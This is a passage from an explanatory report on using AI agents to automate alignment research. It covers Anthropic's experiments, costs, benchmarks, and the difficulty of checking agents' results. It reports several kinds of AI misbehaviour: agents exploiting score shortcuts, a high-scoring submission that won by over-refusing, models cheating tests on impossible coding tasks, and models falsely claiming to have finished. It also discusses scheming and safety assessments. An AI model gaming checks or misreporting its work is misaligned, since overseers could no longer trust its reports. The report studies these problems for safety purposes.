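The big problem with this comparison is that the people never saw a result, so they could not correct a badly chosen setting or abandon an idea that didn't work. The score is a geometric mean, so an idea that fixes two benchmarks but leaves a third unchanged scores zero. A researcher who saw that after the first 30-minute run would work on the third benchmark next, as the agents did.

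In the entries on deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agents' version added pairs of training examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. This taught the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything a user added. The human proposal also had safeguards against contradicting users too often, and instructions for what to do if the training was too weak or damaged the model's capabilities. The human had to guess at these problems in advance, while the agents could find out which ones occurred.

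Selection also inflates the agents' results. Each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the scores are noisy. Even if all 150 were equally good, normally distributed noise would on average put the highest score more than two and a half standard errors above their true quality. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

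The comparison in Anthropic's summary chart for deception is less careful. The chart shows agents closing 85% of the gap and human researchers closing 20%, but the human figure averages six researchers' ideas, while the agents' figure averages the best method from each run. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put the best human idea somewhere between 60% and 70%, depending on whether "20%" means percent or percentage points.

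Neither study gave people the same chances as the agents. In April the researchers could iterate but stuck to existing methods, and in August they could invent methods but not iterate. A fair test would give experienced researchers the same chips and scoring program for several days and let them work however they liked. They might well still lose, since an agent team can run 150 experiments in two days.

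### What the agents and their experiments cost

For the small models, adding the cost of chips barely changes the comparison between $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person. Five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960 in inference. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 hours on an H200, or $225 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, plus something for scoring. One person's eight hours cost $1,200. The agents could therefore try 150 methods for about the price of one untested human proposal. Neither figure includes the time Chen and colleagues spent building the set-up, which involved reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every benchmark they considered.

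For larger models, the chips cost more than the agents. Chen and colleagues also ran teams of twelve agents for a week on two open-weight models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each agent had eight H100 chips, Nvidia's previous generation. If these agents also cost $4 an hour each, inference cost about $8,000 per run. Each run used up to 16,000 chip-hours, which would cost up to $40,000 at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. Experiment compute would then cost up to five times as much as the agents' labor, though the models were much smaller than the largest commercial ones.

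These runs used Petri audits for scoring and covered ten kinds of harmful behavior at once. The average rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger one. In the larger model's run, the agents found the winning method after about three and a half days. They submitted 112 more attempts in the remaining 80 hours, and none did better.

More compute might have raised the scores further if the researchers had been less strict about refusals. A model can look safe by declining to answer, so Chen and colleagues rejected any submission that refused harmless requests more often than the original model. In the run on the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got 48 points but failed this check, and the best one that passed got 22. The agents had found an easy way to raise the score, and a less helpful model would have won if people had not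 anticipated it.

### An agent trains a stronger model

In the test closest to a lab's real work, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a copy saved partway through its training). Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 against 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The checkpoint had already received some training on alignment-related data, but not most of what Anthropic normally does. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method.

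In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best one closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint and a perfect score on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's best dataset had only about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data.

This doesn't mean that 2,400 examples can do most of what Anthropic's alignment training does, because Sonnet 5 was optimizing for this audit, while Anthropic's training has to address many behaviors the audit doesn't measure. Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that compares a narrow fix with a much broader one. The 65% is also the best result from more than 50 attempts on the same audit. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive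 the further training on other tasks that a model at this stage would normally get.

Still, the result is much better than the one on Claude Sonnet 4. In that experiment, researchers took a method that agents had found on small models and tried to make it work on a large one. Sonnet 5 ran its whole search on the large model, so its method didn't have to transfer from smaller ones. If this explains the difference, large models need their own searches, each requiring a lot of experiment compute and a lab willing to provide a checkpoint.

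### Whether agents need directions from people

The two studies appear to conflict on whether human guidance helps. In the first, giving the agents different starting directions improved their results, though agents without them still reached a little under three times the human score. In the second, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own.

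If the directions in the first study helped only because they were varied, a varied set of human ideas should also help in the second study. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* partly tests this with an experiment on jailbreaks. Some teams got a different human idea for each of their five agents, others got one idea to share, and others got none. Over seven runs of each kind, the teams with no human ideas did slightly better, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

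But the variety in those teams didn't last. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and measured how evenly the agents used them, on a scale where 3 bits means equal use of all eight. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one. The difference disappeared after about 20 methods, and later all the teams were near 0.4 bits, meaning nearly all the agents were working on the same kind of method. In the first study, by contrast, the starting directions kept the agents spread out. So the jailbreak experiment shows that different starting ideas don't guarantee a varied search, but it is weaker evidence on whether a search that stays varied would do better.

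The two teams also guided their agents differently. Wen and colleagues gave vague directions and left the agents to develop specific ideas. During development, they also tried giving agents a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, and the results were much worse. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice, and agents wasted compute by committing to them. Chen and colleagues gave their agents complete proposals and told them to implement those faithfully before changing anything. Agents may benefit more from good but vague hints than from detailed plans.

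The agents in the second study also had plenty of human ideas to draw on, even without being given directions, because all the teams started with a survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used one known technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues took away the survey and internet access, the best score on sycophancy was 20.7%, compared with 29.4% for agents that had the survey but no internet. They ran each condition once, so the difference could be noise. But it suggests agents can do without a researcher's advice on problems that researchers have already written a lot about.

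The second study provides stronger evidence because Wen and colleagues ran only one team of nine agents in each condition, so luck could account for some of the difference. The second study also used a newer model, which may need less help. Agents no longer seem to need people to suggest methods for well-studied failures with good benchmarks. In these studies, though, people still chose the failures and benchmarks and decided which side effects would disqualify a method.

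Human guidance seems to matter more when the task is to create a benchmark. *Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) studied people directing agents that were building benchmarks and found that human involvement was still crucial, particularly in coming up with ideas.

### Studies by outside groups

Both Anthropic teams released their code, but no outside group seems to have published a replication of either result. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) comes closest in form, reusing the weak-to-strong environment to study how two agents persuade and deceive each other. Its scoring tool returns stored results, so the paper can't show whether the original gains would replicate.

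*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on an interpretability task using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. An agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text, and had to find the feature that best represented it among 131,072 candidates. It could write test sentences and see which features responded, but it never saw its final score while it worked and had to submit a single answer.

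The best agent, running on the Chinese model Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features that experts had selected. The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that responded to the right texts (a top score of 92.9, against 98.9), but much worse at finding features that could be used to change the model's output (31.5, against 57.8). Tan and colleagues found that the agents designed reasonable tests but often misread the measurements. An agent that sees its score after every attempt can recover from such mistakes by trying something else, but these agents had to judge for themselves when they had found the right answer.

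In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used human graders instead of an automatic score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 for inference and separate credits for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

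The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with research directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets and gave up on their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing the research.

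Opus 4.8 is the same model that beat the best human ideas on all seven failures in Chen and colleagues' study. It could write the code and run the experiments in both cases, but in the second case it had no numerical measure of its progress and was bad at judging that progress for itself.

Two rejected papers are limited evidence. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The topics were from AI research in general, not specifically from safety. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but developers have since released stronger models, and the team plans to test some newer ones.

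Both agents could see how much they had spent, and their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. They still finished with hours and more than half of their inference budget left, even though their papers didn't meet their own standard for success, so a bigger budget would not have helped them.

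## Choosing questions, measures and directions

The agents that wrote the two rejected papers had money left over, but they could not tell whether their research was any good. Premise 4 is that the work agents can't do will not limit the total. Most of that work comes before or between experiments, when someone has to choose a problem, decide how to measure success, come up with ideas and pick the next experiment. Some alignment research, such as theory, involves few or no experiments. Agents now do some of this work better than experts and some of it badly.

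### Three types of alignment work

In November 2026, Cotton-Barratt divided the alignment work that people might automate into three types. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, given some notion of what the field is aiming for. Conceptual research means using theory or judgment to improve that notion, and to work out how to reach the aim and measure progress toward it. Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training. By this division, the agents in the first Anthropic study did empirical research, and Claude Sonnet 5 did direct alignment work when it wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8.

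Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual research because he can easily imagine agents taking over experiments but not the design of benchmarks. An agent can be excellent at raising a score without being able to judge whether the score measures the right thing. Running alignment experiments also takes many of the same skills as making AI more capable, so he expects AI companies to develop those skills anyway. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it has no reliable signal of progress. He therefore sees little need to speed up the automation of experiments, and more need for people who can specify which measures agents should try to improve.

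Wen and colleagues reached a similar view from running their agents. They wrote that the main bottleneck in alignment research was moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations, by which they meant finding models, data and scores that agents can keep improving on without overfitting. If they are right, agents shift the shortage from one kind of researcher time to another. Compute then becomes the limit only if agents can also do much of the design work.

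### Choosing the next experiment

Once someone has set the problem and the scoring measure, agents are already better than most experts at deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding. Its eight open-ended AI research tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data, modeling human preferences and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The first model then decides what to do next. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

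Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paid them to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours before they started. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and budget, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and the model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

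A researcher who gets the same result from half the chip time has in effect doubled the lab's experiment compute, so this kind of taste can relieve a shortage of chips. Compute may also supply some of this taste. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it became 1.38 times as efficient at 53% higher cost, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

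The three-month doubling time measures how quickly models reach a given result. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. A safety team that wants a method better than anything people have found should give more weight to the 14.6-month figure.

The tasks also had a clear score. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn made a second version in which the model was told that submissions would be scored but not how. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts had worked with the score, so 0.54 probably understates the model's relative efficiency. But the drop is consistent with the rejected papers, whose agents also had no score.

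Models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. The best experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This looks like a habit that developers could correct with training or an instruction.

### Generating ideas

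Chen and colleagues' agents did well on familiar failures without ideas from researchers, which leaves open whether agents can have new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted in their tasks. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. Most of the better solutions combined known methods. The experts didn't invent anything either, as 20% of their solutions were standard recipes, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified known methods. Forty hours on one chip may be a poor setting for invention.

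*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes two earlier experiments by Si and colleagues. In the first, experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human experts' ideas (5.64 against 4.84) without knowing which were which. In the second, people carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, spending roughly 100 hours on each, and reviewers lowered the AI ideas' scores after seeing the results. The people carrying out the ideas had changed only details of the experiments, so the fault lay mostly in the ideas and in how reviewers had first judged them. The models were much weaker than today's, but research ideas are probably still hard to judge on paper, which favors agents that can test an idea for a few dollars over anyone, human or AI, who has to choose the best one in advance.

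The similarity of agents' ideas is harder to fix. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas that Si and colleagues' system generated were distinct. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that newer agents' ideas were 7.5% less varied than those in human papers in the same research areas, measured by the distance between ideas. The gap was only about a third smaller when the ideas compared came from different language models, so a funder can't get human variety just by paying for several companies' models.

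Agents can produce less familiar ideas when required to. In a small test, Chen and colleagues had a model score each proposed method for novelty and let the agents try only those that scored high enough. On a 100-point scale, the winning method's novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41. The new methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. With one run for each failure, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that spending more money can produce some novelty, as long as a score can separate the good ideas from the merely strange ones.

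### Building a measure

In both Anthropic studies, people did a lot of work to build that score. Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark only if it had at least 25 independent test cases and the untrained model scored between 5% and 90% on it, so that there was something to fix and room to fix it. They had to read about 50 items for each benchmark and needed four to six benchmarks for each failure, which comes to 200 to 300 items per failure, not counting rejected benchmarks. If each item takes two minutes and people's time costs $150 an hour, the reading takes roughly 7 to 10 hours and costs $1,000 to $1,500, which is more than the agents' inference, at most $960. Other teams can reuse a benchmark until models improve enough to make it too easy.

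Wen and colleagues removed patterns in the data that might give away the answers, but agents still found shortcuts. On the math problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right. On the coding problems, agents worked out which language model had written each solution and which models tended to be correct. Both tricks raised the score without using the weak teacher. The researchers had not foreseen either one, and methods built on them even passed a test on data from a different source. Wen and colleagues therefore had the agents search on the chat data, where such tricks were harder to find.

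Agents might instead build the measures themselves. *Aligning Autoresearch*, by a team from Meta and three universities, tested this by having an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 create a benchmark of ten research tasks and revise it over ten rounds. In each round, AI models attempted the tasks, and a judging model checked whether the tasks were correct, feasible and useful. The benchmark was meant to pass these checks while keeping the models' scores low, because a test that every model already passes can't measure progress.

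The team varied how much help a person gave the agent. In one run the agent chose its own subject and got no help. In others, a person stated the subject in a sentence, or wrote a detailed specification and picked out source material. The table shows two models' scores on the resulting benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 did not help build them. In the rebuttal benchmark, the model judges whether a researcher's reply to a peer reviewer resolves the criticism.

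| Human help | Muse Spark 1.1's score | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (agent's own subject) | 90 | 98.0 |
| One sentence (rebuttals) | 84.4 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and sources (rebuttals) | 43.5 | 65.9 |

On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, the detailed help lowered Claude Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4. On a third, about repairing code with hidden faults, the agent got stuck after five rounds. The team then continued the run both with and without advice from a person, who told the agent to give the models a job lasting several hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade the repaired code by how it behaved. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the final benchmark with this advice and 88.1 without it.

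People clearly helped, as the team concludes, but the evidence is thin. The unaided condition was a single run on a different subject, and the detailed specification always came with hand-picked sources, so either the specification or the sources could explain the gain. Muse Spark 1.1 is also weaker than the best current models. The three pieces of advice are general enough that a team could write them down once and give them to every agent, so providing them would not make people a bottleneck.

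This study is compatible with *TasteVal*. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their models a problem and a score, while the Meta agents had to produce problems and scores for others. An agent can be better than experts at working on a problem it is given and still need their help to produce problems and scores.

Nobody can build benchmarks for some failures yet. Chen and colleagues point out that a problem may be new in the most capable models, or so rare in weaker ones that it never seemed worth measuring. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Each measurement of these takes many long runs, so compute could be the limit even when the test is well designed.

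### Choosing a problem

In both Anthropic studies, people chose the problem. It is hard to test whether a model could choose well, because the value of a research direction may take years to show. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which is unrelated to *TasteVal*, therefore compares models' choices with the judgments of experienced safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. Most models did little better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which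 were among the best at long practical tasks.

With only 92 pairs, each model's result could be off by about 10 points. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Judging these pairs is closer to choosing a problem than comparing two answers to the same question would be. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers may be small on these pairs.

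The human figure is also somewhat doubtful, because researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before their discussions. Discussion and the removal of less confident judgments raised this to 68%, and keeping only the pairs with clear differences in score raised it to 77%. The models made their judgments without any discussion. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, who may all be wrong about which projects will succeed. It shows that models have not yet learned what experienced researchers agree on.

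*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) studied a later step, narrowing a broad problem to a particular question. Agents read the earlier literature and proposed ideas, and the study used a checklist to compare these with what human researchers had done next in a real paper. The ideas fully matched 24% of the items about the broad problem, but only 5% of the items about the gap in existing research, and the same share for the motivation and the method. An idea can differ from the published one and be just as good, so these figures don't measure quality. They do fit Africa's view that agents can find the right area and that the hard part is choosing the precise question within it.

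### Developing theory

Models have disappointed safety researchers most at conceptual work. Hobbhahn, in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, finds them much worse at it than their coding ability would suggest. In the areas he knows best, such as evaluations and scheming (an AI system's covert pursuit of its own goals), their ideas were poor, and they seemed to settle for any passable answer. He expects training to help quickly, but training needs a grader, and the grader can reward only what it can assess. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three benchmarks of reasoning on questions that experiments can't readily settle, which should give the field firmer evidence than one person's impressions.

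Resolution, a new nonprofit, nonetheless thinks theory is a better candidate for automation than experiments. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution argues that theory has more sources of ground truth than the pursuit of empirical metrics. A valid proof establishes its theorem for good, whereas a model can score better on a benchmark without becoming safer. Researchers can then test the theory's predictions by experiment, which gives them a second way to catch false progress. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is likewise most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and he hopes to use it to help automate the remaining, conceptual research.

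Mathematical results from 2026 support half of this argument. In March, Africa expected mathematical work to be automated 6 to 12 months later than machine learning experiments. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, and the Navier-Stokes proof followed in September. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that nobody has read it all, but the Lean community certified it within a day. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that checking a major proof usually takes months. Agents can now both prove and check, so more compute can take the place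 of more mathematicians on a problem that somebody has stated precisely.

Alignment has few problems of that kind. Mathematicians have agreed on what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to show since Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859. Resolution aims to prove, for example, that a training method such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, makes unsafe behavior as rare as one likes given enough training and data. But somebody first has to define unsafe behavior and decide what to assume about the training. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions describe anything people should worry about. If they don't, the proof is no more useful than a high score on the wrong benchmark.

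Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and says that models lack the judgment of the best researchers. Its theories will rest on simplifying assumptions that don't strictly hold for real neural networks, so even formally proved results will need experimental support. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to organize its automation around their research taste.

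A second difficulty is that people may not understand the proofs. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof ought to give people insight, and that a text nobody can follow falls short of one. This standard is debatable in number theory, because a theorem is true whether or not anyone knows why, but it matters more in alignment. If a guarantee rests on assumptions that hold only approximately, engineers need to know which assumptions it depends on most and what happens when those are slightly wrong. They won't learn this from millions of lines of verified code unless a person or another agent turns the proof into an explanation.

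Easily produced proofs could still help with the definitions. An agent might derive the consequences of twenty candidate definitions of honesty, and researchers could drop the ones with absurd results. Africa thinks new ways of checking such formalizations would speed up conceptual work more than anything else, but in March expected AI to make conceptual work only about twice as fast within 18 months. The forecast about mathematics was too cautious, and this one may be too. So far, though, the famous results have all answered questions that people had already posed.

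### Missing skill and missing decisions

People still do some of this work only because current models do it badly. Models fail to repeat experiments, they build tests that are too easy, and their judgments of research proposals often differ from those of experienced researchers. Better models could fix all of these problems, and Baig and colleagues expect that future models could close the gap on their benchmark.

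Other tasks need a person to decide what people want. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made their larger models refuse harmless requests more often. They could not have determined by experiment how much helpfulness is worth giving up for safety. A model might predict fairly accurately what most people would choose. But if researchers simply adopted its prediction, one AI system would be defining good behavior for another, and any flaw in the first system's values could pass into the measure meant to detect such flaws.

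Building a benchmark takes both skill and decisions of this sort, and the Meta study gives some idea of the proportions. On the rebuttal benchmark, a sentence about what to measure made little difference, while detailed instructions and good sources made a large difference. The decision about what people wanted took one sentence, and the rest was know-how, which models can acquire. If that were typical, the maximum speedup from automation would rise a good deal as models improve. For example, if people do 20% of the work and models learn three-quarters of that, the human share falls to 5% and the maximum speedup rises from 5x to 20x.

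A concept like deception, however, takes more than one sentence to define. Africa gives the example of defining "deceptive alignment", roughly a model's pretense of good values during training, so precisely that a researcher could write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. People often discover what they meant only when they see something that fits their definition but isn't what they wanted, like the chatbot that never gives in to a user even when the user is right. They then have to look at the results and revise the definition, and they will see such cases more often when agents produce results faster.

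## Checking what the agents produce

Someone has to check the agents' results before anyone relies on them, and checking can take longer than the research did. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes giving coding agents a subject, a set of papers and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 papers and 8 programs of laboratory experiments, mostly in optimization theory and the physical sciences. At metered prices their work cost a little over $15,000. If a person needs three working days to check each item, checking all 53 would take more than seven months. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, the checking would cost about $190,000, more than 90% of the combined cost of the agents' work and the checking.

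The three days are a guess, and Gusev and Bernal Neira think it is more likely too low than too high. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, so they can't just throw the rest away. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

### The cost of a checked result

A similar calculation for alignment research can start from Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which 800 agent-hours cost about $18,000. If a run of this size yielded 80 results worth checking, and each took an experienced researcher four hours at $150 an hour, checking would take 320 hours and cost $48,000, or 73% of the $66,000 total. The 80 results and the four hours are made up for illustration.

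Each checked result costs $825, of which $600 (73%) pays for checking and would remain even if the agents were free. Running ten times as many agents would leave that share unchanged but raise the checking time from 320 hours to 3,200. The original run lasted five days, so a lab that repeated it every week would need eight full-time reviewers. All of them would have to be experienced researchers, whom the field is short of.

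An automatic score lowers the cost of checking because people no longer have to read every result. If a program ranks the 80 results and a researcher checks only the top five, checking costs $3,000, or 14% of the run's total cost. But someone has to build the score first. If that takes two weeks of a researcher's time, or $12,000, people's time accounts for 45% of the first run's cost, falling to 19% over ten runs that use the same score.

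This works only if the score is good enough that nobody needs to read the other 75 results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* used benchmarks instead of open-ended human judgment. But a score helps little when every result is a different kind of claim. One benchmark can score eighty methods for reducing deception, but it probably can't score eighty explanations of why models deceive people.

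Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest borrowing a method from factories that produce too many items to inspect each one. Experts would check a random sample of the claims that agents had accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models changed. The sample doesn't have to grow with the output. If experts check 300 results and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the results are wrong, whether there are 3,000 or 3 million. At $600 each, those checks cost $180,000. That is far too much for a run of 80 results, but if a field's agents produced 100,000 results a year at the same cost per result, the checks would add less than 1% to the cost of running the agents.

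Sampling is therefore a good answer to the worry that review will limit total output, provided the experts recognize errors when they see them.

### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think that in alignment research, experts often won't. They distinguish tasks by how well people can judge them. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree.

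Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. It's hard to specify what makes a picture show a bus, but anyone can tell whether it does. On a hard-to-supervise task, human judgment is systematically wrong, so an expert's approval doesn't show that the work is correct. Asking more experts won't help if they share a bias. In the 19th century, for example, physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether, despite lacking evidence for it.

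Bowkis and colleagues then imagine a chain of AI systems in which each generation of agents helps people align the next. Every round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is scheming. To be useful, the assessment has to show low risk and be calibrated, meaning that among systems with an estimated risk of 1%, about 1% really are scheming. If the assessment is good enough, people deploy the new system, which helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues set aside deliberate sabotage by the agents, which would make checking harder, and ask how the plan could go wrong without it.

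A single piece of safety research can be wrong even if its measurements are accurate. Researchers can't safely give a very capable system the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or small models that they have deliberately made deceptive. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the real system. Tasks that look well defined also require smaller judgments. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for and how to interpret each transcript. Once agents also invent the measures, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that uses it.

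The other way is to combine sound results badly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. To use invented numbers, suppose each paper's method would miss a scheming system 20% of the time. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and all ten methods fail when it is, the chance that all ten miss it is about 5%.

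A hundred more papers that rely on the same theory would leave the risk at 5%. This limits how much more compute can help, because extra research reduces the risk only if it could be right when the existing research is wrong. To find such research, someone has to notice which assumptions the existing papers share, and some of those assumptions may not be written down anywhere.

### Why agents' errors may be harder to find

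Human researchers make both kinds of error too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect more trouble from agents:

- **Optimization pressure.** Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- **Alien mistakes.** Agents make mistakes that people don't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
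- **Correlated research.** Agents that share weights and training data are likely to go wrong together.
- **Volume.** A safety assessment may draw on far more studies, with more hidden connections between them, while reviewers have less time for each.
- **Arguments that people can't follow.** A method for aligning a superintelligent system may depend on concepts that no human reviewer understands.

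These reasons are mostly arguments rather than measurements. The best evidence for the first is that models already present failed work as success. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But they say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The fourth reason would apply equally to a thousand extra human researchers, and the fifth is about systems that don't exist yet.

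In most sciences, later work eventually corrects the errors that reviewers miss. Physicists gave up the aether after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. The problem is worse in alignment because the decisive test may be unsafe to run. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, people may find out only after deploying a misaligned system. By contrast, a researcher who is wrong about how to make a model more capable usually just gets a disappointing score and tries again.

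This is a strong argument about the final safety assessment of a dangerous system, but it doesn't cover all alignment research. If a fix for sycophancy fails in today's chatbots, users will complain and the developer can retrain the model. Agents can do a lot of useful work on such failures before anyone has to trust an assessment that can't be tested safely by deploying the system.

### Judging the process as well as the result

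In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To decide whether to trust a string theory textbook, a reader could work through its claims or look into its authors' reputations and the peer review. Most evaluations combine the two. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were a superintelligence.

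Someone reviewing a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. This is less certain with an agent, so the same amount of reading establishes less. Researchers can also get evidence about the agent by studying how its behavior carries over from tasks they can grade to tasks they can't, or by examining its internal workings. Such evidence could save a lot of review because it applies to everything the agent produces, while reading one paper gives evidence mainly about that paper.

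Carlsmith also compares alignment with other fields. In some research, the main question is whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, such as biology and physics, people ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Scientists have a fairly good record of answering these fuzzy questions, which Carlsmith attributes to experiments and mathematics. He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science. In one of his examples, researchers trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. Other researchers can propose and test explanations for a result like that faster than a biologist could, because they can experiment on the whole model and their experiments run at computer speed.

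Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, by which he means work that no experiment or proof can settle before people have to rely on it. He compares it to philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where disagreements last a very long time. He thinks that even the safety case for a human-level automated researcher is partly conceptual, because someone has to fit different kinds of evidence together. So he, like Bowkis and colleagues, doubts that people can reliably judge the final assessment. They differ more on individual experiments, where Carlsmith expects roughly the same difficulties as in other sciences and Bowkis and colleagues expect errors that are unusually hard to see.

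Carlsmith suggests using agents to work on evaluation itself. For example, they could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and run many experiments on which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. That would be a good use of compute if review is the bottleneck. He also points out that agents could continue the research during review, with people stepping in only when they found a problem. But if agents produce results faster than people read them, the problems people find will be in older and older work.

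### Leike's case for optimism

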